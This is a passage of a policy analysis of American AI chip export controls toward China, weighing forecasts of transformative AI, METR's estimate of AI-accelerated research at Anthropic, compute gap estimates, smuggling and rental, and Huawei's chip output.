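Patel compared compute to enriched uranium, which also has good and bad uses, and Huang called this "a lousy analogy". The comparison works against Patel because uranium has a threshold. A chain reaction grows only above a critical mass, which depends on the metal's shape and surroundings, because too many neutrons escape from a smaller piece. A state with slightly less uranium than a bomb requires therefore has no bomb. Nobody has found a similar threshold for compute, but a listener who takes the comparison seriously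 will end up believing there is one, which is the claim Patel rejected.

The uranium comparison works better after the first bomb, when more uranium means more bombs, just as more inference compute means more copies of a hacking model. Patel also told Huang that America has more nuclear weapons than anyone else and still doesn't want to send enriched uranium anywhere. He is right that being ahead is not a reason to supply a rival.

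His premise is wrong, though. Countries routinely export low-enriched uranium for power stations, under international inspection, while they guard the highly enriched kind. Huang could have used this in his favour, since selling older chips and keeping the best ones looks like much the same policy. But piling up low-enriched uranium does not produce a bomb, whereas Huang insists that developers can make up for weaker chips by joining more of them together. Inspectors can also check that uranium is still in the reactor, but checking that chips are still in a data centre would not show how they are being used, because the same chips can run a shopping assistant in the morning and a hacking model in the afternoon.

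## Whether the decisive period is near

Extra chips help China most if they arrive shortly before a decisive period, so the case for refusing them depends partly on when that period will come. People who call it near can mean that very capable models will soon exist, that such models will soon speed up their own development, or that they will soon change which countries are powerful. The narrow-moment argument needs the third claim. A model smarter than any scientist would not be a reason for America to refuse China chips unless having it first brought a lasting advantage. The argument could hold even if models didn't speed up their own development, but its supporters rely on that speedup to explain how a lead of a few months could become a lasting one.

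### Has the date slipped?

Ding writes in ChinAI that his joke about AI always being two years away comes from what people have told him since he began working on AI governance in 2017. He treats the move "from 2026 to 2028" as the latest example.

The two forecasts are worded differently, but a system that appeared in 2027 would satisfy both. In January 2025 Amodei called the AI he had in mind "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". In May 2026 Anthropic described 2028 as the year "when we expect transformative AI systems to have arrived", which sets a latest date. Both texts are about what Amodei calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI more capable than everyone might be "only 1–2 years" away, which means early 2027 to early 2028.

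The early end of the forecast has therefore slipped by about a year, and the late end by between a month and a year. This is a smaller delay than Ding suggests, and the original forecast period does not end for another year.

His complaint applies better to Anthropic's deadline for policy. The May paper says policymakers' decisions "this year" will determine the future of transformative AI, and that people will probably look back on 2026 as America's "breakaway opportunity". Only a few weeks of 2026 remain. If Anthropic says in 2027 that the opportunity is still open, Ding will have a good case, even if the models arrive on time.

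Forecasts also move closer. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will become an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The group's dates became slightly earlier again in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). These revisions show that forecast dates don't always recede, but they don't make the forecasts more reliable.

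### The forecasters' record

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 40 per cent a year early and 94 per cent by September 2026. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow.

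Only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and Todd thinks the error was slight, because what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. He doesn't say how to extend this to longer forecasts, and the method makes a big difference. The middle of Amodei's range was about two years away when he wrote. If company leaders are up to a year late, the AI he predicted should arrive by January 2028. If they take up to three times as long as they predict, it could arrive as late as January 2031, close to when the AI Futures Project thinks China may be making advanced chips in quantity.

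Todd's "almost everyone" is too strong for forecasts of a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for several tests were mostly close, including 40 per cent on FrontierMath against an actual 40.7. The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low. Cybench tests hacking, the ability that worries Patel and matters most to his argument.

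The AI Futures Project has also graded its own best-known forecast, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the same progression would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The scenario was therefore too fast, but the figure would have been zero if its date had always stayed two years away.

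### Did progress hit a wall?

MacCarthy wrote in a February 2026 commentary for Brookings that scaling "seems to have hit a wall", with modest gains on some tests and no dramatic breakthroughs. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, had risen from 142.7 to 156.2 in the year before he wrote. By 9 June it was 162.5, a gain of more than six points in under four months. It had risen less than four points in the 17 months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

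He had a stronger case about scaling in the narrow sense of giving models more parameters, data and computer time. Epoch AI found that the index rose by only 6 points a year for models of the older kind. The rate has been 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Amodei's essay on DeepSeek, developers had added a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and the stage was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. This stage also runs on chips, so even if one way of using more compute was giving poorer returns, developers had found another.

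MacCarthy's condition for a blockade was that superintelligence be close, and a rising index doesn't prove that it is. But his main reason for thinking it wasn't close was that AI progress was stalling, which turned out to be wrong.

Epoch AI's index also does not show that progress is getting faster. Its trend has been a straight line since September 2024. No model released between 9 June and mid-August beat the June score, but that pause is well within the usual variation. If AI were strongly accelerating its own development, the line should eventually bend upwards. The main evidence that AI has begun to do so comes from inside one company.

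### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

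The published estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which gives a speed-up of 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

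Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic, a leading supporter of the narrow-moment argument, blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

On this subject, Anthropic had been playing down the emergency that Ding accuses it of using for its own purposes. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section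 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches that threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, plausibly because AI is automating the work. In a stock-market filing in early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks, judging by METR's report, that Anthropic had already met it. Anthropic could meet the threshold partly based on a forecast, so an announcement that it had done so would not independently confirm METR's measurement.

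#### One company or the whole industry?

When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

Epoch AI's public scores suggest another possible reason. The score of Anthropic's best model rose by about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. Over the same two periods, the rate of improvement for the best model from any company rose by a factor of only 1.2. Anthropic was three points behind OpenAI in September 2025 and slightly ahead by June, so some of its acceleration may have come from catching up. Both ratios are sensitive to the end date, and fall to 1.4 and about 1 if the second period runs to mid-August.

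Public scores also leave out companies' unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration is clear only when these models are included, and that including them raised the estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9. He may be right, but METR had access to unreleased models only at Anthropic. The narrow-moment argument is about America's lead over China, which depends more on the pace of the whole American frontier than on that of one company.

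#### What a doubling would involve

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argues that a doubling is more impressive than it sounds. Suppose chips and algorithms each normally supply half of the growth in effective compute. If total progress doubles while chips grow no faster, algorithms have to improve three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because the easiest discoveries would run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

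If this is right, a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace, which suggests that chip supply holds research back a great deal, as Patel and Amodei say. But Cotra assumed the square root rather than measuring it, so the calculation can't show how much chips matter.

Even a tenfold gain in labour could fall well short of full automation. A model can save researchers a huge amount of time by writing code and running experiments while people still supply the best ideas, and the supply of those ideas may then limit how much research can speed up. Lorica also points out that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

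*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes experts as divided over whether AI's growing role in research points to full automation or just extends existing tools. METR's figure counts against the second view, since a doubling would be a lot to get from ordinary tools.

The AI Futures Project drew a much bolder conclusion from METR's estimate. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress by much. That milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of reaching the milestone before 2029 at 50 per cent. The group calculated from METR's figures that AI was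 multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

METR's result surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. But the new forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence. If the true speed-up is closer to the 1.4 that METR found across all developers, there is much less reason to expect the earlier date.

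### From better models to more powerful countries

Amodei defines the AI he forecasts as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to do anything a person can do through a computer. One of his examples is proving unsolved theorems, which AI now does. Todd says that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October but, as most forecasters expected, has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. Models have become extremely capable in at least one field without any obvious change in the ranking of nations.

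Amodei made the link to national power in his ChinaTalk interview by asking listeners to imagine a new country of 10 million people who were all brilliant in every field. "Presumably, that does a lot of things to national power," he said. It probably would, but this was a thought experiment. How soon the power would follow depends on adoption, which Ding thinks could take at least a decade.

Hacking could matter sooner. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who reacted to Mythos Preview by saying that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". Ding is not convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders. He points to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which reported that its work with Mythos showed many of its systems were already fairly well protected. If defenders benefit as much as attackers, better hacking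 models might leave the balance between countries roughly unchanged. The first country to have such a model still has an advantage until the other side gets one, which is enough for Patel's argument but well short of permanent dominance.

### What would bring the period to an end?

A period is decisive only if the countries' positions are much harder to change after it ends. If AI kept improving by 14 points a year for the next 20 years, progress would be very fast, but no short period would be decisive, because a country that was behind in 2028 could overtake in 2035. Anthropic says the opportunity to lock in a lead may not stay open for long, mainly because an advantage in compute compounds.

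So far, no leading AI company has pulled away from the others. Between October 2025 and June 2026, first place on Epoch AI's index went from OpenAI to Google, back to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, although the last change was well within the margin of error. METR thinks AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research during much of that time. But these companies can all buy the best chips, so their changes of position are weak evidence about a rival that can't buy them.

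METR's assessment measured the speed of one company, so it doesn't test whether positions are hardening. If AI doubles everyone's pace, followers speed up along with the leader. The leader escapes only if its research gains more speed from its models than the followers' research gains from their own models and the ideas they copy. Anthropic evidently thinks copying still works, since it told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

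Cotra identifies another way followers could catch up. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so a developer needs more and more help from AI to keep up its new pace. If that help stops growing, the leader slows down and the others can close the gap. If it grows faster than the discoveries get harder, the leader keeps accelerating, and a lead of a few months might become permanent. METR sees no obvious obstacle for the next year, which favours the accelerating case, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

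People may also have some choice over when the period ends. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no substantial slowdown, but Amodei himself has called for the industry to slow down. If it did, the decisive years would come later, and Chinese chipmakers would have more time to prepare.

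## Whether refusing chips leaves China with less compute

Refusing to sell China chips affects a decisive period only if it leaves China with less compute during that period than it would otherwise have had. Huang told Patel that China has plenty of compute, and also that America has a hundred times more than anywhere else. Published estimates of the American advantage vary from three times to about 200 times, largely because people count different things.

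### What the estimates count

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used shipment data from SemiAnalysis to project that American companies would have access to 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and Chinese companies to 4.6 million. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also isn't adjusted for chip performance, and 1.9 million of China's chips were H20s or a similar model, which Nvidia had weakened to satisfy American rules.

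A fairer unit is the H100-equivalent, a chip's peak speed divided by that of an H100. An H20 counts as 0.15. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, the 4.6 million chips come to about 1.9 million H100-equivalents. That total may be too high, since CSIS counts 790,000 A800s and H800s, two older models, while ChinaTalk counts fewer than 240,000.

ChinaTalk's own total of 2.8 million is higher because it includes smuggling (0.45 million) and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad (1.03 million). Legal imports account for another 0.46 million and Chinese designers for 0.90 million. The world's stock was about 20 million, so everyone else had roughly six times as much as China. The Chinese government's figure is lower. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) puts it at 788 exaflops in June 2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s, but official statistics presumably omit smuggled chips and foreign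 data centres.

The gap in yearly output is much wider. Anthropic wrote that Huawei would produce 4 per cent of Nvidia's compute in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, figures that come from Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire multiplied the performance of each planned chip on the two companies' roadmaps by an estimate of how many they would make. The 4 and 2 per cent figures assume that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, which he called aggressive. His median case halved the chip counts, which put Huawei's share at under 3 per cent in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027.

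The aggressive case has held up better than the median one so far. It put Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000 chips, which matches Epoch AI's current estimate. For 2026, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are far more powerful, so Huawei's expected output is equivalent to 0.88 million H100s, a little under 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

Anthropic also says that America will have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if America strengthens its restrictions. This is a forecast under a stricter policy, not a measurement of the present gap. Anthropic attributes the figure to "one study", which it doesn't name.

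For a large training run, the size of a single site also matters. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated how much heat the cooling units on and around each building could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could draw. They excluded buildings with little cooling, and looked for water vapour and moving fans to see which of the others were running. They couldn't see the chips, so they assumed that each building holds whatever Huawei was selling four months before it opened.

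This gave them about 113,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The true figure could plausibly be from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match Horinger, though CSIS warns that China could hide large clusters in places that already use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters.

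| Quantity | China | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, end of 2025 (CSIS) | 4.6 million | 14.3 million (United States) | 3 |
| Stock of compute, in H100-equivalents (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million | about 17 million (rest of the world) | 6 |
| Large single sites, in H100-equivalents (Cottier and Bye) | 81,000 (Horinger) | about 1.1 million (Colossus 2) | 14 |
| Output in 2026, in H100-equivalents (Epoch AI) | 0.88 million (Huawei) | 23 million (Nvidia) | 26 |

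Electrical power is a poor substitute for any of these. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists 170 megawatts in operation, with fewer than 500 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips draws about 14 kilowatts and provides as much compute as 20 H100s, nearly three times as much for the same power. The fully powered, empty data centres that Huang described would therefore provide much less compute than American ones of the same wattage, even if China had the chips to fill them.

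#### "Plenty" and "a hundred times"

Huang is right that China has plenty of compute if he means enough to train one very good model. A country with 2.8 million H100-equivalents can spare 100,000 for that. But Chinese companies don't seem to have enough for everything they want to do. They pay smugglers for chips, and they rent more compute abroad than all of China's chip designers had supplied when ChinaTalk made its estimate. Shilov (2026) reported in September, in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips in other countries because it can't meet demand at home.

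A hundredfold advantage is far too high for the stock of compute, for which Tao quotes estimates of about five and ten times. A hundredfold is closer to the truth for what China could make in a year without foreign parts. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia would out-produce Huawei almost 200 times over in 2026 if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. That excludes 750,000 Huawei chips with slower memory, which Chinese factories can probably supply. Including them brings the ratio below 50. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that implies a ratio of American to Huawei production between 43 and 111. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei's newest chips alone at under 1 per cent of what its American competitors make.

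Huang's hundredfold figure, read in the way most favorable to it, weakens his wider case, because the fewer chips China can make, the harder it will be for China to replace the ones America refuses to sell.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

ChinaTalk estimates that smuggling and foreign rental supply just over half of Chinese companies' compute. The American rules have therefore kept much less compute from these companies than someone reading the rules would expect.

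SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, which suggests an even larger leak. A server of eight H100s uses about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.2 million H100s. If the chips were all Blackwells, they would provide as much compute as about 2 million H100s. ChinaTalk estimated that chips equivalent to 0.45 million H100s had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with an upper limit of about 1.3 million.

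Nanos and colleagues have published part of the evidence. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. This gap doesn't prove smuggling, because Taiwan records the first country a server goes to, while China records where it was made. If a server goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia, China counts it as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China.

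The price of the servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia is stronger evidence. Nanos and colleagues divided the total value of these servers by their number and got an average of $350,000 to $450,000. Ordinary servers cost a small fraction of that, so AI servers must make up much of the trade. The average rose sharply in 2026 and is now higher than the average for servers going to the United States.

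These public figures account for at least $11 billion of trade in 2026. At $400,000 each, that is 27,500 servers, which would draw about 0.4 gigawatts if each held eight Blackwell chips. So the published trade data support roughly a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest may have arrived in earlier years or by other routes (Nanos and colleagues think the largest source is re-export from the United States), but outsiders have to trust SemiAnalysis's private data for that. Some of the servers could also have contained chips that Nvidia had a licence to sell. There is good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but much weaker evidence for the 1.5-gigawatt figure.

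In May, BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that a Chinese company could not get around the rules by buying chips through a foreign subsidiary. But until November 2026, it could usually rent chips legally from another company that owned them. Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* (2026) describes how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, gained access to Blackwell chips through a company based in Malaysia.

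ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese labs could train large models on chips rented overseas, because of the delay in sending data that far. A reader replied that distance hardly matters for training and that Chinese rules against exporting users' data are a bigger obstacle. The reader seems to be right. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in data centres in Southeast Asia.

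Smuggling chips and renting compute abroad are both worse than buying chips openly. Nvidia doesn't service smuggled chips, which makes a large cluster of them harder to keep running, and a foreign company that rents out compute can lose its chip supply when Washington changes the rules. Refusing to sell chips has certainly made compute more expensive and less reliable for Chinese companies, but it has been less successful at keeping compute from them altogether.

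### What became of the H200

The H200 licences capped volume and excluded military users. IFP points out that officials must also refuse a licence if the order would divert chips from American customers. This could have been a severe limit, because Huang said at the time that Nvidia wouldn't be able to meet demand.

The Chinese government's wishes mattered more than the American terms. eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* cites a Reuters report that about ten Chinese companies had American approval to buy H200s but had received none, because Chinese officials discouraged the purchases to help domestic chipmakers. Deliveries began only in August, and licensed sales reached $2.4 billion in the last full quarter before Nvidia stopped shipping.

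If an H200 costs about $27,000, Nvidia sold roughly 90,000 chips that quarter, its best. That is 3 per cent of the three million that McGuire had warned about selling in 2026. He thought three million chips would give China more compute in a year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

McGuire had also argued that Beijing was blocking Nvidia's weaker H20 "almost certainly" as a negotiating tactic, to get permission to buy a better chip. But when America offered one, Chinese officials still held their own companies back from buying it. Beijing evidently puts some value on protecting Huawei and its other chipmakers, even if that means having less compute now. This weakens the case that withholding chips deprives China of much, because China had been refusing to buy them. But Beijing can reverse this choice at any time, and it would have good reason to if a decisive period were approaching.

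### The rule of November 2026

BIS announced the rule against rental on Monday 16 November (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), and the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it on 19 November. BIS skipped the usual public comment period beforehand, but companies with sales already under way have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licences.

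Earlier controls mostly covered where a chip was and who owned it. The new rule also covers who uses it, so exporters have to investigate who owns their customers. It singles out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because the commerce secretary judged buyers there unusually likely to pass chips on. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to get TSMC to make their chips. McGuire says TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the American controls.

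The first effects came within three weeks. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Companies that run data centres for Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia hardware, and banks have paused lending to such projects.

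Nobody has yet measured how much compute China has lost. The rule controls shipments, so Chinese companies can presumably keep using the million or so H100-equivalents they were already renting, at least where the operator doesn't sell up. The companies first lose growth in their compute. They may also move to data centres in the United States, since chips that stay in the country aren't exports. Nanos and colleagues say that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre there and use it from China.

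It is also uncertain how well the rule will be enforced, because the Commerce Department, which has to enforce it, may have opposed it. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally drafts chip rules itself, but its press release said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this one. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, McGuire took this to mean that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule "to the bitter end".

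### Can Huawei fill the gap?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output of AI chips will nearly double in 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from them, up from $7.5 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* reports that 4 million AI chips were sold in China in 2025, of which Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million and Nvidia about 2.2 million. By May 2026 Huang was saying that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei. Forkast, which quotes him, also cites a Bernstein Research forecast that Chinese suppliers' share will rise from 17 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2027, and that their capacity will exceed Chinese demand by 2028.

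Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market is a misleading measure of how far they are replacing the supply of American chips. If America withheld every chip and Chinese factories made no more than before, that share would jump to 100 per cent while China's supply of compute fell. Replacing the American chips depends on how much Huawei can increase its production, which for now is limited mainly by memory.

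Chinese companies had bought more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before America restricted its sale in December 2024. Huawei used much of this in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the rest to run out in 2026. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips this year, but only about 240,000 would have high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories. Another 510,000 would depend on the foreign stockpile or on smuggled memory. The other 750,000 would be a new chip, the Ascend 950PR, which does not use high-bandwidth memory. Huawei designed it for the stage of inference that processes the user's request, where slow memory matters least.

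CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, is expanding fast. Even so, Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises this research and predicts that Huawei will improve a great deal by 2030 without catching up. Epoch's forecast is hard to reconcile with Bernstein's unless Bernstein expects Chinese demand to stay low, and low demand is unlikely if AI is as useful as both sides in this dispute believe.

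DeepSeek's experience shows that Huawei's chips were also hard to use. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, but could not complete a training run even with engineers sent by Huawei, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis reported that the attempt delayed the model, and that DeepSeek still relied mostly on Western hardware to answer its users.

Others have since got further. Zhipu built GLM-5 on Chinese chips, and the delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim at length. Epoch AI thinks Chinese labs could help Huawei as American labs helped Nvidia, by finding the faults in its software and showing its engineers what the next models will need. A shortage of chips pushes them to do this, which is a real drawback of refusing chips, though it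 develops over several years.

#### Did the controls create the Chinese effort?

China was trying to build its own chip industry before the first broad American export controls in 2022. Beijing set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced its Made in China 2025 strategy the following year. Huawei released the software for its AI chips in 2018. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also reports that Chinese chip production began years before the current AI boom.

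Anthropic goes too far when it uses this history to argue that refusing chips doesn't accelerate Chinese self-sufficiency. Nvidia says it had 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, so Huawei had government support but few customers. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent now place large orders with Huawei, but would mostly have bought Nvidia's chips if they could. The controls brought buyers to a Chinese effort that was already under way, and Beijing's pressure on those companies has added to the effect.

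Huawei can already sell everything it makes, so more buyers don't help it much. For the next couple of years, refusing to sell chips to China probably raises Huawei's profits and improves its software more than it raises its output.

### Why controls on machines work more slowly

Cottier and Bye assume that a chip can be at work in a data centre about four months after its sale, so refusing the sale deprives China of that chip's computing power within months. By contrast, a chipmaking machine has to go into a factory, which may take two years or more to build, and engineers then have to tune the process until enough of the chips work. Epoch AI assumes another five months to turn a silicon wafer into finished chips. Meanwhile, the machines China already has will keep printing chips for many years if it can get parts and repairs.

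The memory controls followed the same pattern over a shorter period. BIS published them on 5 December 2024 in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. Chinese companies had stockpiled memory beforehand, and that supply has lasted for most of the two years since.

The delay has been longer still in lithography. The Netherlands, home of the only company that makes EUV machines, has kept them out of China since 2019. SMIC still reached 7 nanometres in 2022 with older machines, by printing each layer of a chip in several passes. This method is slow, spoils more chips, and gets harder with each step to a smaller size. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of 5 nanometres before the end of the decade, or China's own EUV machines to matter until after 2030. CSIS had reported that Huawei was aiming for volume production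 with Chinese EUV machines by 2027.

Huawei can't replace Nvidia's chips now mainly because of the chipmaking machines that America and its allies refused to sell China years ago. New controls on equipment will hardly affect China's compute in 2027 or 2028, but they would matter much more if the decisive period came in the 2030s. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories. How close it gets will depend partly on the tools those factories can buy in the next few years.

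### What a sale adds

The effect of a sale on China's compute is smaller than the number of chips in it. In H100-equivalents:

net gain = chips delivered − Chinese chips displaced − chips that would have arrived anyway

Nvidia's sales displace few Huawei chips at present, because Huawei has more orders than it can fill. If Nvidia's sales ever did satisfy Chinese demand, Huawei could sell the displaced chips abroad. Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028 includes this, with China exporting older chips because it has American ones to use at home. Huang fears Huawei's spread across Africa and Asia, but the shortage of chips in China has held Huawei back there so far, and Nvidia's sales would relieve that shortage.

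The number of chips that would have reached China anyway is much harder to estimate. A company with a licence for H200s might cancel an order with a smuggler or give up a lease in Malaysia, in which case the sale would add little to its compute. Or it might keep those sources and use the H200s as well, which is more likely while compute is scarce.

Suppose Nvidia sold China a million H200s. The figures below are invented, to show how the same sale could have very different effects.

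| Situation | Delivered | Chinese chips displaced | Would have arrived anyway | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling and rental are easy | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 | 450,000 |
| Smuggling and rental are difficult | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 850,000 |
| Chinese factories have spare capacity | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |

Under the lead formula with g at 12, a net gain of 850,000 chips on a stock of 2.8 million would shorten the American lead by five or six weeks, if Chinese companies spread the chips across all their work. The roughly 90,000 chips Nvidia sold in its best quarter would shorten it by less than a week, even if every one was a net gain.

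Forecasts that leave out smuggling and rental make the effect of selling chips to China look larger. In October 2025 IFP estimated that America would acquire 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if it allowed no exports and no chips were smuggled, but less than four times as much if Nvidia could sell the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. The 31-fold figure was never a realistic starting point, given what SemiAnalysis and ChinaTalk have found. It becomes more realistic as the November rule takes hold, and each chip Washington then licenses will add more to China's compute than it would have a year earlier.

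## How soon China matches American models, and what a lead buys

Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones, yet their best models are only months behind. Huang could take this as evidence that compute matters less than his critics think. His critics could answer that Chinese labs make up for the shortfall by using American chips and American ideas, and that a lead of a few months is still valuable. Both arguments depend on the length of the lead, which recent estimates put at between about six weeks and nine months.

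### How to measure a lead

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, separates two gaps that people often confuse. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader had the ability that the follower has today. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach what the leader has today. They are equal only if both sides improve at the same rate. Most published figures are backward-looking, because nobody can measure a forward-looking gap until the follower arrives.

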